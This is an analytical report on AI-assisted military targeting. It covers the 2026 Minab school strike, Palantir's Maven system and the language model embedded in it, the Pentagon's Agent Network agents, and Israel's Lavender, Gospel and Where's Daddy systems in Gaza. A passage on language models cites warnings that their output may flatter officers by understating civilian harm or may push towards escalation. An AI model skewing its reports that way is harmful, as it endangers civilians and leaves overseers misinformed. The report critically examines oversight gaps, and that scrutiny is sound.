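Counting one source twice makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a house is a weapons store, and an informant is four times as likely to report weapons there if it is one than if it isn't. His report raises the probability to 50%. If he tells two agencies and a third treats their reports as independent, its analysts will calculate 80%, even though the second report adds no information. Reviewing an old file again can have the same effect, because the review adds a new date and signature but no new evidence.

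Missing information about civilians is the hardest of these errors to notice, because a blank in a file looks the same whether analysts searched and found nobody or never searched.

### The school in Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. The school stood at the edge of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the school building had once been part of the compound.

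The site had changed long before the strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes satellite images of new walls and entrances, apparently complete by 2017, separating the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found the school had operated since 2016, with murals and signs that anyone could have seen before the strike.

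Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said the school served the children of the Guard's naval personnel and accused Iran of using them as shields. Even if she is right about the parents, the children were civilians and their school was not a military objective.

Counts of the dead vary, partly because people have used the same numbers for different groups. Iran's ambassador in Geneva spoke of 150 students, and Iranian authorities later told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died. State media reported 168 children and 14 adults, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total for everyone, then the Minab prosecutor's later figure of 156, including 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers and seven parents. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of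 War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. These last two counts are the most detailed and nearly agree, so about 156 is more credible than the higher figures. American senators still cited "at least 175" in a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, and Human Rights Watch matched some names and ages on the published lists with those on body bags and caskets. In March, when the US government had not confirmed any toll, Zand told Fox News that every figure came from the Iranian regime. She also asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school.

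### The American investigation

The evidence that American forces hit the school is strong, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported in the first week of March that military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible, and that the two allies had divided their targets, with the United States attacking naval sites in the south. Photographs from Iranian state television showed fragments consistent with an American Tomahawk cruise missile, but a CNN report carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, says that nobody could confirm where the fragments came from. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had told the Los Angeles Times that two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds, and that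 some Pentagon staff knew of American responsibility within hours.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The investigation's findings went to Central Command in April, according to Cohen. Senators then tried to force publication with a bill that would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until Congress receives the unredacted report (Associated Press, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the elections on 3 November. Most of what outsiders know about the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials.

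Those officials agree that the central error was in the DIA's data, which still described the building as part of the base when Central Command used it to produce the coordinates. The missiles were accurate. Newswav notes that satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the compound and a seventh on the school, a pattern that is hard to reconcile with a stray weapon.

According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst had noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter complaining that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after that. The letter asks what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what procedure then requires someone to review the target.

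The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a *New York Times* finding that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, the paint and the pitch were already visible from space, so age alone would not explain the mistake. Either reviewers did not look closely at the picture, or they renewed the old classification without looking at one.

Three sources made a more serious allegation to CNN, that senior officers had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. The rush is easier to confirm, since American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first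 24 hours. The sources described warnings about old intelligence on targets across Iran, and their account doesn't show that anyone told the officers about a school.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years, and Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that leaving the team out of planning was also deliberate. They were unsure whether a review would have saved the school. A review would at least have mapped the civilians around the target, whereas target analysts look for the enemy, and the school was easy to recognise in recent images.

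The same shortage affects what the military learns afterwards. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper told senators in May that his command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. This is a count of active investigations, so it cannot serve as an error rate. Officials who spoke to The Intercept (2026) expected hundreds of cases from Iran and doubted that the one remaining specialist could get through them.

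The third phase of damage assessment had not begun by early July either. One American official told Cohen that the general's investigation replaced it and that the two could not run together, but another source said they could have. Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

### Was it a war crime?

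In September the UN mission concluded that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's finding that the school was "the intended point of impact", meaning that the missiles hit the building American forces had aimed at. The mission argues that those forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and recklessly went ahead. Neither the finding nor this argument requires that they knew the building was a school.

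The case depends on what the people who approved the target knew. The mission cites the failure to update the database, along with remarks by President Trump and Hegseth dismissing measures that protect civilians. Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began, according to Michigan Public (2026). Such remarks are weak evidence about one target among a thousand. The warnings that CNN's sources describe would be much stronger evidence, because a commander who knows his files are years out of date knows that some are probably wrong.

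The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, but it is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal trial's. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which will consider the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

### Did AI play a part?

The US military had classified the school building as a military site years earlier, and the entry was already wrong when staff loaded it into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Central Command used to assemble its targets. No public evidence shows that AI misidentified the school.

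Software may still have helped to choose the school from a longer list. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site came out of Maven as one of the recommended targets for the first day, but they didn't explain how much of the ranking the software did and how much people did. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but that total doesn't show whether the school was one of them.

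The officials' main complaint is that some of Central Command's staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say where this expectation came from. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven did not do so adequately before and that staff were wrong to count on it, but it doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check because they relied on Maven.

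CNN's sources describe almost the opposite failure, in which the targeting platform flagged old intelligence and senior officers overrode the warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different system from the one staff trusted, or if the officers who overrode them never told the people preparing the targets.

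## What does targeting software do for the people who use it?

The Maven Smart System, which Central Command used to assemble its targets in Iran, shows its users a live map of a military operation. They can use the map to open drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports, mark a possible target, choose an aircraft or artillery unit to strike it, and watch the result. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the map. Many of the image-recognition models come from other companies and from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.

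Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, after the war on Iran had begun. In October the Marine Corps announced that it was opening the system to all its commands. The user count is a poor guide to how many people choose targets, because many people use Maven for routine work. Marines, for example, now file their situation reports through a Maven application, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

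The table shows how a target moves through the system. The middle column draws on CSIS and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The last column adds the checks that the US military normally applies to its targets.

| Function | What the software produces | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Joining data feeds | One map with video, images, reports and the positions of friendly forces | Judge which sources are current and reliable |
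| Marking objects | A box and a label on a picture | Confirm, correct or reject the label |
| Preparing a nomination | A request that moves along the chain of command, with supporting material | Establish that the object is a lawful target and obtain approval |
| Ranking aircraft and weapons | A list of units that could strike, compared by time, distance and fuel | Choose one, weigh the danger to civilians and order the strike |
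| Tracking progress | Live video and the movements of the forces involved | Notice changes and stop the strike if necessary |
| Assessing damage | New images of the target, stored with the earlier material | Decide what the weapon hit and whether it was the right target |

### Joining data and marking objects

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Analysts used to collect this data from separate systems, some of which gave them only printouts. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

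Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, recalled that people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. This is a founder's recollection, not a measurement, but if the figures are right, halving the time spent on gathering would leave about 17 times as much for analysis. A commander could use the extra time to examine each target more carefully, or to examine many more targets as briefly as before.

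A shared map can help analysts notice that two sources disagree, but only if both are connected to it. For example, an analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab was in a system with no link to the main targeting database. A map can also hide differences in quality, because a ten-year-old database entry and a satellite image from this morning may appear as similar symbols.

The image-recognition models search satellite images and drone video, drawing a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. People could not look at all of this material. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

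Early versions of the software worked badly. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, tells Hendrix (2026) about its first trials in Somalia. The software examined each frame of video separately and recognised an object in some frames but not in others, so its marks flickered on and off. It also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it. A specialist then worked alongside them to adjust it. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Some sceptics changed their minds when the software found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, but Manson says it remained unreliable for years.

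The public figures on accuracy are old. Manson reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate fell to 30% or less in snow. Developers have had more than two years since then to improve the models. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a newer figure, attributing to CSIS a finding that "targeting error propagation" is 25% under variable conditions. That phrase suggests mistakes passing from one step to the next rather than the share of objects the software mislabels. CSIS's own explainer on Maven does not include the figure.

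Even a current accuracy rate would not show how far to trust a detection, because that also depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles in an area include 100 missile launchers. Software that finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks 2% of the other vehicles will mark 90 launchers and 198 harmless vehicles, which are called false positives. It has classified almost 98% of the vehicles correctly, yet only 31% of its detections are launchers. The user has to find and reject the false positives, and is also unlikely to notice the ten launchers that the software missed, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them.

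### From a detection to a strike

A detection becomes a target nomination when a user selects it and sends it for approval. The 18th Airborne Corps practised this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Staff identified and located each object, filtered out those they could not lawfully attack, prioritised the rest and assigned them to firing units. Maven carries the request along the chain of command, but a label such as "truck" gives the approving officer very little of the information they need. The truck may be military or civilian, and the evidence for which it is usually comes from elsewhere.

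Maven also ranks the aircraft and weapons available for a strike, and the user picks from them. Once a person has approved the strike, the software can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to the system that controls the artillery, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Nobody has to retype the coordinates, a step that was slow and led to errors.

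The criteria that software uses to rank strike options can affect who is harmed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical target that is about to move. An analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The software suggests a weapon with a larger blast radius and gives a new collateral damage estimate, so the officers can weigh the risk of losing the target against the greater danger to civilians. A program that ranked options by speed and fuel alone might put the same weapon first without showing that danger.

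Supporters of such software stress that it only advises. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned attacks in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the software shapes the choices before a person sees them.

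Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives this reply some support. Maven's developers had identified six points in a decision cycle where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was moving into a supervisory role. A person still made the final decision to strike, which satisfies Deptula's condition, but that person relied on more work that no colleague had done or checked.

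After the strike, users can watch the target on video and store their damage assessment in the system. Some of Manson's interviewees argue that this will improve accountability, because Maven tags each piece of data and investigators can trace it. Outsiders will benefit only if the military releases the material.

### Language models and AI agents

Language models let people question Maven in ordinary language. An officer might ask which air-defence units moved overnight, and the model would search the reports and detections and write an answer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. According to CSIS, one tool works with documents that users upload, and another helps staff apply the rules on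 sharing intelligence with allies. Maven's language model was Claude when the Iran war began, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude's permitted uses has put its future in Maven in doubt.

A summary is harder to check than a box on a picture. The user can look at the picture and see whether the box contains a tank. To check a summary of 500 reports, the user would have to read enough of them to notice what the model had left out or invented. Pentagon officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day.

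Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a model's output may be skewed towards what officers want to hear, for instance by understating the expected harm to civilians, or towards escalation in a crisis. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, and the memo argues that they could plausibly occur in military use.

Accounts of the Iran campaign suggest that the American military used AI for more than summaries. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces were using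 these tools.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user, often in several steps without a new instruction for each. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. The Pentagon says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

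Agents that run continuously would change how a search begins. An officer using a search tool decides what to look for, whereas Agent Network's settings largely determine which developments reach the officer first. The commander may reject every option on the screen and still know little about those the agents discarded.

Some computer scientists and officials doubt that agents are ready for this work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, whose objection rests on a theorem about computation. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or part of a word). If a task needs more operations than the model's tokens allow, the model cannot solve it reliably and may produce a plausible but false answer. The objection applies most strongly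 to models that answer at once. Newer models can write out long intermediate steps and pass calculations to ordinary software, which extends what they can do but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Supervising the agents may be the more immediate difficulty. An intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The same official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, which would increase the number to supervise.

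The agents may also draw on reports that no person has reviewed. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of NGA expected Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. If an agent bases an option on such a report, the commander could be the first person to examine the report or the option.

### Where the performance claims come from

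The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's study, which reports that the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed people involved with Maven and observed one exercise. The study is about how the corps developed the software and deliberately omits details of its use, so outsiders can't check what "performance" included.

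The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the newer cell worked in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets. The figure of 20 covers only the corps' targeting cell and leaves out the 21 or more companies that built and maintained its software. Later accounts have broadened the claim that the newer cell matched the earlier one's performance in exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, for example, write that 20 people accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000.

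American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The American radio programme Fresh Air calls the same total nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq. If that comparison is right, American forces could strike around 500 targets in a day in 2003, without Maven. The tenfold increase would then have to be relative to a smaller campaign, or to something other than the most the military could strike. Manson says the first-day total need not be due to AI. Planners can prepare targets long before a war, and the number they can strike also depends on how many aircraft, ships and missiles are in place.

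The claims of a tenfold gain from image recognition and a further fivefold gain from language models come from Manson's book. CSIS traces them to an anonymous official at NGA, an agency that has a stake in Maven's success because it produces some of the models. Retellings differ on what increased. CSIS refers to the speed of targeting, while GZERO Media (2026) reports that the number of targets Maven could process rose from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's account of an extract from the book, reports that American forces went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that the number then rose to 5,000.

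The record of the Iran campaign contradicts the idea that American forces were hitting 5,000 targets a day:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | About 500 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | About 340 |

The figure for 96 hours comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who also gave the 38-day total at a conference in September. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a similar estimate from CSIS of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. By these figures, the daily average over the next three days was roughly a third of the first day's total. Maven may still be able to process 5,000 targets a day, but if so, something else limited the campaign, such as the supply of weapons or of targets worth attacking.

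These figures all measure speed or volume, and Admiral Cooper's statement that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds is also about speed. Speed is valuable against fleeting targets, but a wrong identification also leads to a strike sooner when the process is faster.

To find out whether Maven makes targeting more accurate, researchers would need to know how many of its detections were false, how many approved targets matched the descriptions in their files, and how actual civilian harm compared with the estimates. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Pigman. CSIS nevertheless concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It notes that users can validate the software's labels, but this does not show how well they do so.

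Pressure for speed could shorten those checks. Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Independent evidence may also become harder to get. Tom's Hardware cites a Brennan Center report that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

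### Ukraine's Delta and NATO's Maven

Ukrainian forces use Delta, a shared digital map of the war, to combine reports of enemy positions from drones and other sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven because both gather intelligence from many sources, mainly to support targeting. The two are used in rather different kinds of war. In the war with Iran, American staff used Maven to plan strikes on distant bases and buildings, while a Ukrainian drone crew using Delta may be only minutes from a vehicle that appears on the map.

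A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identified targets and put them on a map. Chatham House, which quotes him, doesn't link this figure to a named system. Like the American numbers, the figure, about 1,700 streams a day, measures how much material the software handles, not how many of the marked targets are real.

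NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's operations. NATO members don't share all their intelligence with one another, so they need to control who can see what. Maven can restrict data by a user's role and security clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. A common map can prevent allies from striking the same target twice or hitting each other's troops. It can also spread mistakes, because officers from one country may see another country's label on a building without seeing the intelligence behind it.

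### Uses beyond choosing targets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that armed forces have neglected other uses for this kind of software, such as ammunition supply. Artillery units that find targets faster also run out of shells faster, and their reports on remaining stocks are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate. Software could combine these reports with planned attacks, available trucks and road conditions, and keep a draft supply order ready for a commander to approve. Mistakes would also be easier to discover than in targeting, because a unit can count the shells when the truck arrives, while an error in a target file may go unnoticed even after the strike.

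Their other example is the schedule for air attacks, which takes 72 hours to prepare. Planners have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and often a refuelling plane. They do much of this work in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters can end up with different versions, which could lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. A single system would reduce that danger and let commanders change their priorities sooner.

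This second example is more closely tied to targeting than the first, because one stage of the schedule is developing and nominating targets. A shorter cycle could leave analysts less time to discover that a building's use has changed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that both proposals carry new risks. They consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because small units keep much of the necessary information in their own files.

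The Pentagon has begun to move in this direction. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports work on logistics, military readiness and budgets. Stanley told the September conference that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, and he asked whether those supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years.

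The same technology could also help staff keep track of civilians. Software could compare new satellite images with old ones and warn planners about changes like those at the school in Minab. It could search maps and public records for clinics and schools near each target, or alert a crew when people approach during an attack.

False alarms matter much less when software checks targets for signs of civilian use than when it identifies targets. If software wrongly marks a car as a military vehicle, the people inside may die, but if it wrongly flags a barracks as a possible school, analysts lose some time on an extra review. Developers could therefore set the checking software to warn on weak evidence. If it had flagged 10% of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, staff would have had about 100 more files to examine before the war began.

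Software that warns planners about civilians would still miss people inside buildings, and planners might take the absence of a warning as proof that nobody is there. Phone data could reveal where families have taken shelter, but an armed force could also use it to find people to attack. Commanders would also need staff to investigate the warnings, but Hegseth has cut Central Command's civilian-harm team and closed the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

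## How was software used to nominate people and buildings as targets in Gaza?

In Gaza, the Israeli military needed large numbers of new targets within days. About 48 hours after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, chief of staff Herzi Halevi told the Israeli cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth for this exchange.

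The Israeli military reportedly used three software systems to help find targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings, Lavender scored people as likely militants, and Where's Daddy signalled when a listed person came home. Most public knowledge of them comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The main account of Lavender is the article *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, reprints much of the article. The Israeli military disputes the article's central claims.

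| System | Reported inputs | Reported output | The military's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance data | Buildings and other structures to attack | A tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | A score from 1 to 100 for each person | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
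| Where's Daddy | Phone locations and a list of people | An alert when someone on the list enters a family home | None in its public explanation of these tools |

### Gospel and the supply of buildings

A targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts used the Gospel software to process intelligence faster than people could alone, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported in November 2023 that the Israeli army was generating more potential targets than ever while loosening its limits on civilian casualties.

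The targets that Gospel reportedly proposed included military sites such as tunnels, as well as the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Intelligence analysts have described power targets as civilian structures that the army attacked to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the May 2021 operation "the machine" produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was comparing how fast the army found targets, not how many it struck.

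The number of strikes rose sharply in 2023. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war (about 430 a day), more than twice the total for the entire 51-day war of 2014. By mid-December the total exceeded 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). These totals cover every kind of target, so they don't show how many Gospel proposed.

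### How Lavender scored people

Abraham's sources said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score estimating how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers gave it data on people whom Israeli intelligence already considered members. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for them in surveillance data on everyone else. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

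In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. With this method, developers label some people as examples of what they are looking for and leave everyone else unlabelled, so the software receives no confirmed examples of civilians. An unlabelled person who gets a high score may be an undiscovered militant or a civilian who resembles one. Human Rights Watch, which examined the presentation, believes the tool was either Lavender or another system with the same underlying technology.

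Outsiders don't know exactly which characteristics raise a person's score. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". It suggests characteristics such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often, though civilians fleeing bombs also change phones and move house.

The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. They said that at its peak it flagged up to 37,000 people as potential targets. That figure counts everyone flagged, whether or not the army attacked them. The military denies that any such kill list existed.

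### The 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and concluded that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. According to Abraham's sources, the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's results without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

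The sources said that for suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day, and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The expected civilian harm still had to be examined afterward.

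One officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 37,000 hours, or more than 4,600 eight-hour days, to spend an hour on each. The army therefore could not have examined everyone on such a list carefully without far more staff or time.

B. said the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. Checking the person's sex could not reveal this. B. still defended the method, saying that he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Another officer argued that the army could not spare the time to investigate junior militants individually and had to accept some errors. B.'s argument has some force, since grief and anger can distort judgement, but whether the software was better depends on how often human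 analysts would have been wrong about the same people.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

The 90% figure comes from the officers' description of an internal check, which no outsider has audited. It is also ambiguous, because software that finds 90% of fighters may not be right about 90% of the people it flags. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 adults that includes 20,000 fighters, software that found 90% of the fighters and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people. About 35% of the people flagged would not be fighters.

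The table compares this with two other meanings of "90% accurate" in the same invented population. The software finds 18,000 fighters each time.

| Meaning of "90% accurate" | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the people it flags are fighters | 2,000 | 10% |
| It finds 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 9,800 | 35% |
| It classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of the rest correctly | 98,000 | 84% |

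Abraham's account fits the first meaning best, because the staff reportedly checked people whom Lavender had already selected. In that case, Lavender would have wrongly flagged 10% of the 37,000 people it selected, or 3,700 people.

Even this figure depends on what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked for an affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed people who did not fight, so a civil defence worker might have counted as correct. The sample size matters less. If the staff checked 400 people, for example, chance would usually have moved the result by no more than about three percentage points.

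Checking that targets were male would correct only some of the errors. If half of the 9,800 people wrongly flagged in the main example were women, and all the fighters were men, removing the women would leave 4,900 civilians among 22,900 flagged people, or about 21%. If the software had flagged almost only men, the check would change very little.

### Where's Daddy and the family home

Once the army had marked a person, it had to find them. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home, usually at night, because its surveillance systems could easily link people to their family houses. Where's Daddy and similar programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home.

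One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He came to see this as a serious decision that the army had left to relatively junior officers.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that can alert operators in this way, but could not confirm other technical details. A phone's location can also be misleading. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, a soldier recalls a strike on a man who had gone out and left his phone at home, where the strike killed his two young daughters. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts the soldier's testimony.

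Other witnesses in the film say that the military hacked phones, listened to a target's family, and used children's words to confirm that their father was home, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). Listening is better evidence than a phone's location that the man himself is in the house, but it also means that the officers knew children were with him.

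According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. This supports the claim that the army often bombed families in their homes, but it doesn't show which of those strikes began with an alert from the software.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) published an explanation of its Gospel and Lavender software in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. It calls the claim that AI selects targets autonomously "completely false". By its account, Gospel suggests objects that may have a military connection, and an analyst independently examines the basis for each suggestion. Lavender organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve each target that an analyst identifies.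 An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

The IDF's account mainly describes what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what officers did during the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be partly true if the written procedure stayed in force while officers cut their checks to a few seconds. They conflict directly on whether the army authorised this. The sources say it gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's results, while the IDF says its rules do not allow technology to make such decisions.

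The description of Lavender as a database is also hard to reconcile with the presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, if the tool he described was Lavender. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He was a serving officer speaking at a university, so the evidence that Israel has a scoring tool doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

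The IDF says its tools have made targeting more accurate. In a statement published in the NZ Herald, it said they had "minimised collateral damage". Its explanation includes no error rates or casualty comparisons to support this. Records of how often analysts rejected the software's suggestions, and how long they spent on each, would help to show whose account is more accurate.

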